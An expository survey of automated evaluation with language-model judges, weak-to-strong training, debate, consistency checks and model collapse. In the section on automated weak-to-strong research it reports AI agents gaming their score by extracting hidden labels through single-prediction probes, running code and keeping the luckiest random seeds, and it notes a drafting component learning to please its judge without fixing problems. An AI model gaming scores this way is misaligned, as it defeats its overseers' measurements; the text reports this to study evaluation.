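Using a judge from a different model family removes the simplest kind of self-preference, because the judge isn't scoring its own work. It may still favour models that resemble it, and most shared errors remain. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but this falls to 80% if they make exactly the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch passed the cases Jev was uncertain about to a language model. Even when they used the human labels to choose the best cut-off for uncertainty, accuracy rose by no more than 2.7 points above the best single judge. A second judge also can't supply information from a document that neither judge has seen.

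Reference answers help more with shared errors, because the judge no longer has to work out the answer. They work best for questions with one correct answer, though some judges make basic mistakes even on those. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 judges, including two simple text-matching rules, on comparing answers to trivia questions with reference answers. People agreed on this task more than 98% of the time, but even the best judges' overall scores differed from human scores by up to 5 points. Many of the models, which were older ones, sometimes rejected an answer that was identical to the reference. One of the text-matching rules, which checked whether the answer contained the reference, ranked the nine models being tested about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did.

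For open-ended work, a reference can make judging worse. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge the original news article improved its precision, the share of its complaints that point to real errors, but adding a correct summary as a reference removed 82% of that improvement. The judge probably treated acceptable differences from the reference as mistakes. Showing it the most relevant 11% of the source worked much better, and it still found 98% of the errors it could find with the full text.

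Rubrics break quality down into separate criteria for a judge to check. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, stating the requirements reduced false complaints more than any other addition. But a rubric does not supply missing facts, and the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study shared their errors despite having the same written criteria. Wahi rewrote a judge's rubric over six rounds, but the gains soon levelled off. The only reliable improvement came from fixing the order in which the judge produced its output.

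A judge using a rubric can also rank models correctly but exaggerate the differences between them. For *EuroExec* (2026), Arnal, Denfir and colleagues had 47 business experts write 413 questions and grade answers from six models. An independent judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, graded the same answers. Its rankings agreed with the experts' average better than individual experts agreed with each other. But on a five-point rubric, the experts scored the best model 4.14 and the worst 3.04, a gap of 1.10 points, while the judge scored them 4.54 and 2.72, a gap of 1.82.

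With a checklist written for each question, the judge no longer overrated the best model. It found that the model met 61.0% of the requirements, while the experts found 61.9%. The judge still underrated the worst model, scoring it 27.2% when the experts scored it 37.8%. Developers who use such scores to measure progress could therefore mistake a small improvement for a large one.

Giving a judge tools is the most direct way to address missing information. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that can run code, inspect files or look up documents before deciding. If a program's output settles the question, this also removes errors that the judge shares with the model it is judging. But the judge still decides what to check and how to interpret the result, so it can overlook the same problem even with tools. The survey compared five such judges on three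 benchmarks and found uneven gains. Those benchmarks mostly measure agreement with people's preferences, though, so they may not show how well a judge gathers evidence.

Some checks don't need a language model. Kumar and colleagues used a much smaller program that tests whether one statement follows from another. Given the source text, the program found 92.7% of the errors, while a language model found 91.5%, and it produced a quarter fewer false positives. On summaries, which often paraphrase the source, the program did little better than chance.

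Wahi combines a language-model judge with fixed rules that can override it. The system keeps a proposed change only if it passes mechanical checks, then passes the judge's review, and does not lower the measured pass rate. The test sets also include "canary" cases that a system can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score shows that it cheated. The judge can still be a weak point because the component that drafts changes retains the judge's objections between attempts. It can learn to write changes that the judge will accept without fixing the original problem.

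## Judging work that no human can check

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Each has a definite answer, and a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run code but got no human hints, solved 49 of them. Several of those 49 answers seemed wrong at first, but when the researchers consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. The experts' corrected solutions all agreed with Astra's answers.

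Mistakes in an answer key matter more as models improve. If a key is right for 90% of the questions, a model that is right 98% of the time scores about 88%, and a perfect model scores 90%. At that level, the score reflects the key's errors more than the model's, and training on the key would penalise right answers. Reviewers also tend to recheck a question only when the model's answer differs from the key, so they miss cases where both give the same wrong answer.

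*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In three test sets drawn from public sources, only 4 of the 152 failures were the model's own mistakes. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading. One grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6*P*/18.

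On another test, in condensed matter physics, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one. The increases on four of the other tests are less reliable. Reviewers of those tests examined only the questions the model had failed and removed the flawed ones, so any flaws that helped the model remained.

In all these cases, experts could settle the matter by redoing the calculation. If no such check is possible, we can't tell which is wrong when a person and a model disagree. We also can't directly measure how often a judge is right, whether the judge is a person or another model.

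### What a weaker judge can save

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The judge then passes 82% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which understates the model's accuracy by eight points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula,

pass rate = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀),

where θ is the true accuracy, *q*₁ the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *q*₀ the share of wrong ones that it rejects. The pass rate is a reliable measure of θ only if the judge is perfect.

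Kim and colleagues found that when a judge marks models against its own answers, better models lose marks for correcting its mistakes. This can even put models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Model A is right wherever the judge is and on 5 more questions, while model B is right on 15 more. Their true scores are 85 and 95, but the judge gives A 95 and B 85. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this complete reversal happens whenever the models are right everywhere the judge is. In a more realistic test, the judge was Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate on a general-knowledge benchmark, and it ranked the ten best models in badly the wrong order.

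The standard remedy uses some ground truth to correct the judge. A developer has the judge score a large sample, checks a small random sample properly, and calculates

estimated accuracy = (average verdict on the large sample) + (average of truth minus verdict on the small sample).

This removes the bias, but the correction is only as precise as the small sample allows. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, an optimally weighted version of this method makes each ground-truth label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, even with unlimited verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better. They also prove that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges is right, so such a judge can at best halve the number of ground-truth labels a developer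 needs.

For example, suppose 10 out of 100 answers are wrong and the judge makes 10 mistakes. Even if it catches every wrong answer, all 10 mistakes are rejections of correct answers, so half of the 20 answers it rejects are correct. To estimate the model's accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point, a developer would need 900 ground-truth labels without the judge and 500 with it, however many verdicts the judge provides.

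The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the developer picks the checked answers at random, and that judging is about as hard as doing the task. If judging is easier, the limit rises, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the labels needed by a factor of four. But in Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the reduction was less than a factor of two in almost every case, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. The main exception was a much weaker model. These experiments used models from 2024, but the theorem applies to any judge, including a person.

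This limit is about how far a set of ground-truth labels can stretch. If nobody can supply any, there is nothing to double.

### If the judge's error rates were known

A developer could get around the limit if they already knew how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. In the first example, the judge passed 82% of answers. If the developer knew that it accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, they could calculate the true accuracy as (82 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 90%, without checking any answers.

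In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much it helps to know the judge's error rates exactly. If people label *n* answers and the judge alone scores another *N*, each human label provides as much information as 1 + (*N*/*n*)ρ² labels would without the judge. The judge in this example has a ρ² of about 0.39, so with 500 human labels and 50,000 extra verdicts, the factor is about 40. If the developer has to estimate the error rates from the same 500 labels, the factor is about 1.6.

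The calculation is accurate only if the rates are right. If the judge really accepts 95% of right answers, it passes 86.5% of all answers, and the same calculation gives an accuracy of 95.6% instead of 90%. That error is larger than the difference between many successive models, and collecting more verdicts makes the wrong figure look more precise without correcting it. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, the estimate is most sensitive to errors in the rate at which the judge accepts right answers.

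Since nobody knows the exact rates in practice, they used human labels to find a plausible range for each one and ruled out estimates outside it. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods, and by up to about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. Both are useful gains, but far short of a factor of 40. The tests involved toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, which people can label. To use the method on work beyond human ability, a developer would have to assume that error rates measured on easier work still apply, which nobody could check. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the votes of a panel of judges are not independent, so a panel cannot replace the missing labels either.

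### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

A person's labels may still be useful for training even when they contain many mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. Their measure of success was

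performance gap recovered = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the strong model scores 90% with correct labels, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

A student can beat its teacher because a strong model has usually learned a good deal about the task from its original training, so the labels may only need to show it which of its abilities to use. Across a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. When Burns and colleagues added a training term that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. The method did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most like training a judge. The confidence term is also risky, because it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with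 the teacher.

Burns and colleagues raised two objections to their own experiment. First, GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, which may have made its ability unusually easy to bring out. Such text may not exist for abilities that no human has. Second, a strong model has read so much human writing that it may be better at imitating human mistakes than a small model's mistakes. If people trained it, it might learn to predict what they would say rather than what is true.

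Later work gives further reasons for caution. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that training helped more when the teacher and student were close in size, which is discouraging if AI systems keep getting further ahead of people. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived theoretical limits that depend mainly on the teacher's accuracy and on how well its confidence matches that accuracy. It also warns that training for too long makes the student copy the teacher's errors. According to *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), average accuracy can hide the worst cases, because a student may act confidently on mistakes its teacher cannot detect. *Trust Functions* (2026) therefore treats the problem as learning which of the teacher's labels to trust.

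### Automating the search for better methods

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

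According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also worked on two tasks the agents had not used to develop it, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The next best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. On a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the leading methods produced a gain of only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

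The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each question. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The scoring server hid the correct labels, but agents recovered some of them by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score went up. They also trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. The researchers say they predicted none of these tricks. They detected and disqualified such entries, and recommend using entirely new datasets to test any method that agents discover.

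Both the agents' success and the detection of cheating depended on having correct answers. The gap is defined by a student trained on correct labels, so it could not be measured on work that nobody can check, and the agents would have no score to raise. Anthropic chose the problem partly because success can be measured objectively. In a later project, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery, which again provided a score. The hope is that methods developed on checkable tasks will carry over to uncheckable ones, but the poor result on Sonnet 4 suggests that they may not carry over reliably even to a larger model.

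### Debate in front of a weaker judge

Debate is meant to make the judge's job easier. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers, a weaker judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning side. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. Suppose one debater presents a derivation with 1,024 steps and the other says it contains an error. If the second debater can repeatedly identify which half of the disputed part contains the error, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step. The judge can then check that step, even if the whole derivation is far too difficult for it to check.

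In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges 88%, compared with 60%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate with having the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

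Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge missing information, which also helped the judges in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. A system that surpasses people would have more skill as well as more information, and the evidence that debate can make up for a difference in skill is much weaker.

The main theoretical objection to debate is that a dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that its opponent can detect that the conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step. The opponent then cannot narrow the dispute, because it cannot identify which half of the argument to examine. Debate also rewards whatever persuades the judge, so training may exploit the judge's weaknesses, as it does in other forms of self-judgement. Both 2024 studies used questions with known answers, so they do not show how to tell whether debate has worked when the answer is unknown.

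### Finding errors without knowing the answer

Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. If a model assigns an event a 70% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of not happening, the two probabilities add up to 115% instead of 100%, so at least one of them must be off by 7.5 points or more.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr looked for relationships that must hold between correct answers to related questions, then searched for answers that broke them. For example, a chess position should keep its value after a change, such as a reflection, that leaves the game essentially the same. Yet a chess engine far stronger than any human sometimes gave opposing assessments of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted sports records that got better and then worse again over time, which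 a record cannot do. In a legal test, a model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's history.

The chess experiment found errors in a system that already played better than people, without needing a person to say which move was best. The forecasting and legal tests also needed no correct answers, but the models they used were not clearly better than human experts.

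These checks can show that an answer is wrong, but not that the answers are right. True answers cannot contradict each other, so a contradiction proves that at least one answer is false, but false answers can also agree. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening will always pass the first check, yet the forecasts are useless. A contradiction also does not show which answer is false, so a system could remove it by abandoning the true answer and keeping the false one.

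Using consistency as a training reward is riskier than using it as a test. A model trained to avoid contradictions may become more accurate, or it may learn a single answer that passes the check on every question, as happened with majority voting. A developer can reduce this risk by reserving some checks for testing, but these checks still cannot detect mistakes that are consistent with each other.

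Wen and colleagues' agents found one method that used consistency successfully. It searched the strong model's internal activity for a direction that separated better answers from worse ones, using the rule that the verdict should reverse when the order of two answers is swapped. It then trained the model to give verdicts that were both confident and consistent under the same swap. This recovered 93% of the gap. But the search alone could not determine which end of the direction meant "better", because reversing every verdict leaves them equally consistent, so the method chose the end that agreed more often with the weak teacher. It therefore still needed some outside information, although a teacher that is right a little more than half the time may be enough for that choice.

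### Labels that fit together

Internal coherence maximisation tries to do without the teacher. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). The method looks for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that contains few logical contradictions. For questions *x*ᵢ and labels *y*ᵢ, it tries to maximise

α Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions),

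where *P* is the probability that the model assigns and α sets the balance between the two parts. The search begins with a few randomly labelled examples. At each step the model labels another example in light of the existing ones, and the algorithm repairs contradictions where it can. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally accepts one that lowers it so that the search does not get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

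The labels for different questions have to support each other, unlike in majority voting. If the model has learned a general idea of what makes a mathematical solution correct, labels that follow this idea should be easier to predict than labels that mix right and wrong at random.

On tests of checking school-level mathematics and identifying truthful answers, the method did about as well as training on correct labels. The researchers also tried a task that models do better than people, guessing an author's gender from their writing. Models trained with the method were right about 80% of the time, compared with an estimated 60% for people. This task is closer to the real problem than most experiments in this area, because human judgement was unreliable but records still supplied the truth. The same kind of test could use forecasts of events that have since happened or mathematical statements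 with machine-checked proofs, but not work that has no such record or check.

The main objection is that the most coherent set of labels may be based on the wrong criterion. A model could consistently sort essays by how confident they sound, or consistently predict what people would believe, and either set of labels might be more coherent than the correct one. The method also depends on the model already having a clear idea of what the developer wants. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing, because the model could not tell from the poems that this was the quality to look for.

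The automated research points to the same weakness in related methods. The agents' method that made the student worse at coding relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgements, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics. On Sonnet 4, the researchers thought the method failed because the original model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had only asked that model for a one-letter choice between two answers, so letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal. But in either case, a developer without the correct answers could not have told that the labels had failed to improve.

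## How training on model outputs causes model collapse

Unlike most of the failures described so far, which begin with a wrong verdict, model collapse can happen even when no outputs are judged. The term comes from a 2023 preprint, later published in *Nature* as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data.

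Model collapse has two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, the rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety. Early collapse is easy to miss because a model that forgets everything about topics making up 1% of a test loses at most one percentage point on its score.

### Three errors that add up

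Shumailov and colleagues trace model collapse to three kinds of error. They consider sampling error the most important. It occurs because a finite set of examples misses some things and overrepresents others, and only unlimited data would remove it. The second is limited expressiveness, which means the model cannot represent the data exactly. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two separate peaks gives too much probability to the gap between them, however much data there is. The third is imperfect training, where the learning procedure fails to find the best fit the model could represent.

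These errors occur once in ordinary training, but they accumulate in recursive training because each new model learns the previous model's errors as if they were facts and adds its own. A more powerful model may not help, because it can also fit the noise in its training sample more closely.

### A normal distribution refitted to its own samples

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. The model is an estimated mean and an estimated variance. The first generation estimates them from *n* real values, and each later generation estimates them from *n* values drawn from the previous generation's curve.

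The maximum-likelihood estimate picks the curve that makes the observed values most probable. Its mean is the sample average *x̄*, and its variance is the average squared distance from *x̄*. This variance is slightly too small, because *x̄* lies closer to the sample than the true mean does. The average squared distance from the true mean is σ² in expectation, and measuring from *x̄* instead removes the squared error of *x̄*, which averages σ²/*n*. The expected estimate is therefore

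σ² − σ²/*n* = (1 − 1/*n*)σ².

Each generation loses, on average, 1/*n* of the remaining variance, where *n* is the number of samples per generation. The expected variance after *t* generations is therefore (1 − 1/*n*)^*t* × σ², where σ² is the original variance. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the original variance is expected to remain after 100 generations (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance at σ² in every generation. The variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero, because each generation multiplies it by a random factor, and random factors that average 1 tend to have a product below 1. For example, if the factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, one of each would leave only 0.75 of the variance. With 100 samples the factors stay much closer to 1, but a typical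 run still keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 generations and 0.004% after 1,000. The average across runs stays at σ² because a few runs have enormous variance.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If σ₀ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) at the start, the probability that it still exceeds ε after *k* generations is at most

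(σ₀/ε) × e^(−*k*/(4*n* − 1)).

Collapse is certain in this model, but it can be extremely slow because the number of generations needed grows in proportion to *n*, the number of samples per generation. When *n* is a million, the expected maximum-likelihood variance takes a million generations to fall to 37% of its original value.

Shumailov and colleagues also proved that, with the unbiased estimate, the expected squared distance between the latest curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the mean rather than from lost variety. Each generation's estimate of the mean adds a new random error, and nothing corrects the earlier ones. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, the growth has a limit because the shrinking variance makes later errors smaller, and the expected squared drift of the mean never exceeds σ².

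### Rare events that cannot return

Text consists of separate items such as words and facts, so a model that copies the frequencies in its sample is a closer analogy. Suppose an item has a probability of 0.1%. The chance that a sample of 1,000 items doesn't include it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If it is missing, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it.

If the event survives the first generation, it faces a similar risk in the next. A formula from Suresh and colleagues puts the probability that it survives ten generations at about 16%. With 100,000 samples per generation, the same event appears about 100 times in each, and it has at least an 85% chance of lasting 100 generations. The number of generations before an event disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original data.

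If the process continues long enough, only one outcome remains. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the expected number of generations before this happens is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. They say that with a dataset the size of all public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset, but they expect rare content to disappear much sooner.

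Unlike this model, a real language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, and it can combine what it has learned into phrases that weren't in its training data. A lost phrase could return by chance, but training on generated text does nothing to make the phrase more likely.

Counting examples of a rare category may not reveal what the model has lost. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image models on small mixtures of real clothing pictures and altered outputs of the previous model. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

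### The language-model experiment in *Nature*

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, an open model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They measured its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. The original model scored 115 on a collection of Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuning on real articles from the same collection lowered this to 34.

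The researchers then divided the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on it and repeated the process for nine generations, with five runs in each setting.

When later generations trained only on generated text, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. They still predicted the articles far better than the model had before any fine-tuning, so they had learned something from the generated text. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

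Over the generations, more of the output was text to which the first model assigned a high probability, which fits the loss of rare cases. But later generations also produced some text that the first model would almost never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with text about architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

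To test whether repetition was the cause, the researchers penalised the models for repeating themselves. The models did worse, with perplexity double that of the original experiment.

It is debatable whether this counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues observe that in the preprint's version of the experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That is a clear loss, but performance stopped getting worse, whereas in the theorem about normal distributions it keeps getting worse.

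The experiment also includes a cause of lost variety that the theory leaves out. The models generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial continuations at each step and discards the rest. The training data were therefore a selection of each model's most likely text rather than a random sample of what it could generate.

### Keeping the best images loses variety faster

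Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues studied this kind of selection directly in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024). MAD stands for "Model Autophagy Disorder", by analogy with mad cow disease. They trained one series of image models on 70,000 photographs of faces and another on handwritten digits. Unlike Shumailov and colleagues, they trained every generation from scratch. In the most extreme setting, they trained each model after the first only on images generated by earlier models.

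Quality here means how realistic the generated images were, and diversity means how much of the variety in the real images they covered. Both fell with unbiased sampling. Faint cross-hatching on the faces grew stronger with each generation, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

Most people who generate images instead pick the best ones or use a setting that favours typical images. When the researchers used such a setting, the images stayed realistic but diversity fell even faster. In the digit experiment, the output shrank towards a single version of each digit.

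The normal distribution shows why the effect is so strong. Suppose each generation draws its samples from a curve with only 70% of the estimated variance. After five generations, the expected variance falls to 17% of its original value (0.7^5), and a larger sample does not prevent this. Sampling error alone, with 100 samples per generation, would remove about 5% of the variance over the same period.

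A model that judges its own answers and trains on the ones it rates highest is also sampling with a bias. The selected answers may be better on average, as in the earlier calculations, but the range of answers narrows faster than it would without selection.

Alemohammad and colleagues also found that a fixed set of real images only delayed the decline, while enough new real images in every generation could prevent it.

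### When more data stops helping

Developers use scaling laws to predict how much a model will gain from more data. Its error typically falls as a power of the number of training examples *T*. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to these laws when the examples come from another model.

Their simplest learner memorises the answer to every item it has seen and fails on all others. The item at rank *i* has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−β), so a few items are very common and many are rare. If a generator never produces anything beyond rank *k*, a learner trained on its output has an error of roughly

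*T*^(−(1 − 1/β)) + *k*^(−(β − 1)).

The first term is the ordinary scaling law. The second comes from the missing items, and more generated data doesn't reduce it. With β = 1.5 and *k* = 1,000, the second term is about 0.03. The first falls to the same size at about 32,000 examples, and after that, more data can at most halve the error.

A generator may leave out rare items because its settings favour likely outputs, or because it never saw them itself. In the second case, if every earlier generation trained on *T*₀ examples, the error after *n* generations is roughly

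*T*^(−*c*) + *nT*₀^(−*c*), where *c* = 1 − 1/β.

The damage grows in proportion to the number of generations. With β = 1.5, canceling the effect of ten times as many generations would require 1,000 times as much data in each earlier generation.

The researchers saw similar effects in real networks. They trained one to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task on which networks learn new divisors in sudden bursts. A network trained on another network's answers never learned some of the rarer divisors. They also fine-tuned Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on passages in which the previous model had written the last 32 tokens. The first generation's text was less useful than real text, and the second generation's was much less useful than the first's. The sampling settings favoured likely tokens here too.

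These studies established the mechanism, but they date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are tiny or weak by current standards, so they provide little evidence of how fast current systems would degrade.

### Three rounds with OLMo-2

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues repeated the test with stronger models in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (*Findings of EACL*, 2026). They used OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each round, a model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. The prompt was either empty or contained 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

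The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, together with perplexity on the original training text. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Real tokens in each prompt | Average score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | – | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| 7B, after three rounds | 0 | 58.6 | 11.84 |
| 7B, after three rounds | 3 | 58.4 | 11.99 |
| 7B, after three rounds | 64 | 59.0 | 12.01 |
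| 13B, before | – | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| 13B, after three rounds | 0 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| 13B, after three rounds | 3 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| 13B, after three rounds | 64 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

Both measures got worse in all six cases, though the average score fell by only 0.9 to 2.2 points. The one exception along the way was the larger model's perplexity, which improved to 9.32 after the first round with empty prompts, even as its average score fell.

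The researchers also tried a simple filter on the smaller model's output for one round. They had the model generate three times as much text and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Keeping the middle third left the average score unchanged at 59.9, and keeping the lowest or highest third lowered it slightly. Perplexity on the original text rose in every case.

Continued training can harm a model even when the new data are real, because learning new material can overwrite old abilities. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, distinguish this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, from model collapse. To check for this, Nakamura and colleagues trained the same models on a billion tokens of real text from OLMo-2's second training stage. The smaller model's average rose to 60.6 and the larger one's stayed at 65.3, so the generated text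 does seem to have caused the harm. Another control, which used more of the first-stage text, reportedly raised the smaller model's average to 66.3. That is higher than the larger model's average before continued training, so the figure may be a mistake.

Training a model on its own output should not, by itself, improve it. Pre-training trains a model to give a high probability to the training text. If that text is an unbiased sample of the model's own output, the probabilities that fit it best on average are the ones the model already has. The expected update is therefore zero, and any change comes from sampling noise or from bias in how the text was generated. To learn which of its outputs are better, a model needs some form of selection.

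Whether lost variety caused the decline is less clear. The researchers measured how similar the generated texts were on average and found no consistent link with performance. This test is crude because losing a few rare topics would hardly change the average. The researchers think the poor quality of the generated texts is a more likely cause. GPT-4o chose real text over text that the smaller model had written from empty prompts in 86% of pairs in the first round and 98% in the third.

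### Do human-designed pipelines explain the successes?

Nakamura and colleagues argue from these results that successful self-improvement probably depends on data pipelines designed by people, which "inject external intelligence" into the loop, rather than on the model refining itself.

Their experiment does not test this, because they never ran a carefully designed pipeline on OLMo-2. The comparison is therefore between their failures and other researchers' successes, which involved different models, tasks and measures. The only selection method they tried was a perplexity filter, and a model's perplexity is a poor guide to whether a passage is true or useful.

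The claim also combines several kinds of human help. A person might write the problems, supply a program that checks the answers, or just decide that the model should vote on its own answers. Only the first two bring in outside information during the loop. In Song and colleagues' experiments, people designed the procedure, but the models judged and filtered their own mathematics answers.

So the study supports the narrower conclusion that training on unselected output does not improve a capable model. To test the broader one, researchers could train the same OLMo-2 models on the same number of tokens and add one element at a time, such as human-written tasks, self-judgement or an external check. If self-judgement alone produced no gain, the argument for the broader conclusion would be much stronger.

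### How closely these experiments resemble the training of leading models

The experiments differ from the training of leading models in ways that mostly make collapse more likely. In the harshest ones, each generation's output replaces all earlier data. Schaeffer and colleagues object that new text on the internet adds to the old text rather than replacing it, and that developers also collect more data and filter it better over time. Nakamura and colleagues kept the original weights, which had already been trained on real text, but trained only on new output in each round.

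Most of these experiments also follow a single line of models, whereas generated text on the web comes from many. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies this case. Developers now also use generated data on purpose, often by having a strong model write text for a smaller one. *It's All Training* (2026) even describes a "fully synthetic" recipe for training a language model. Such data come from deliberate prompting and selection, so they are very different from text a model generates without either.

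A self-improvement loop resembles the harsh experiments more than web-scale pre-training does, because each round trains the model mainly on a selection of its latest version's answers. Such loops usually last only a few rounds, so late collapse is unlikely, but early collapse is still a concern. Song and colleagues' models seemed to lose some variety over a few rounds.

Yang, Xerri and colleagues describe a related imbalance, which some researchers call the "Matthew effect". A model keeps producing usable answers to easy problems and few or none to hard ones, so easy problems make up more and more of its training data. This can happen even if the judge never makes a mistake, because the judge can only select from answers the model writes.

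## When real data and selection prevent model collapse

In the harshest collapse experiments, researchers discard all earlier data after each generation. Developers can instead keep the old data, add new real data or filter out bad synthetic examples. Each method can prevent model collapse under some conditions, though researchers disagree about what counts as preventing it.

### Keeping the old data

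*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of handling old data. Under replacement, each model trains only on the previous model's output. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original real data plus the output of all earlier models.

They worked out the difference for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model estimates the weights from *T* real examples, whose values include random noise with variance σ². It then generates *T* new values with its estimated weights and fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. The first model's expected squared error is

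*E*₁ = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1).

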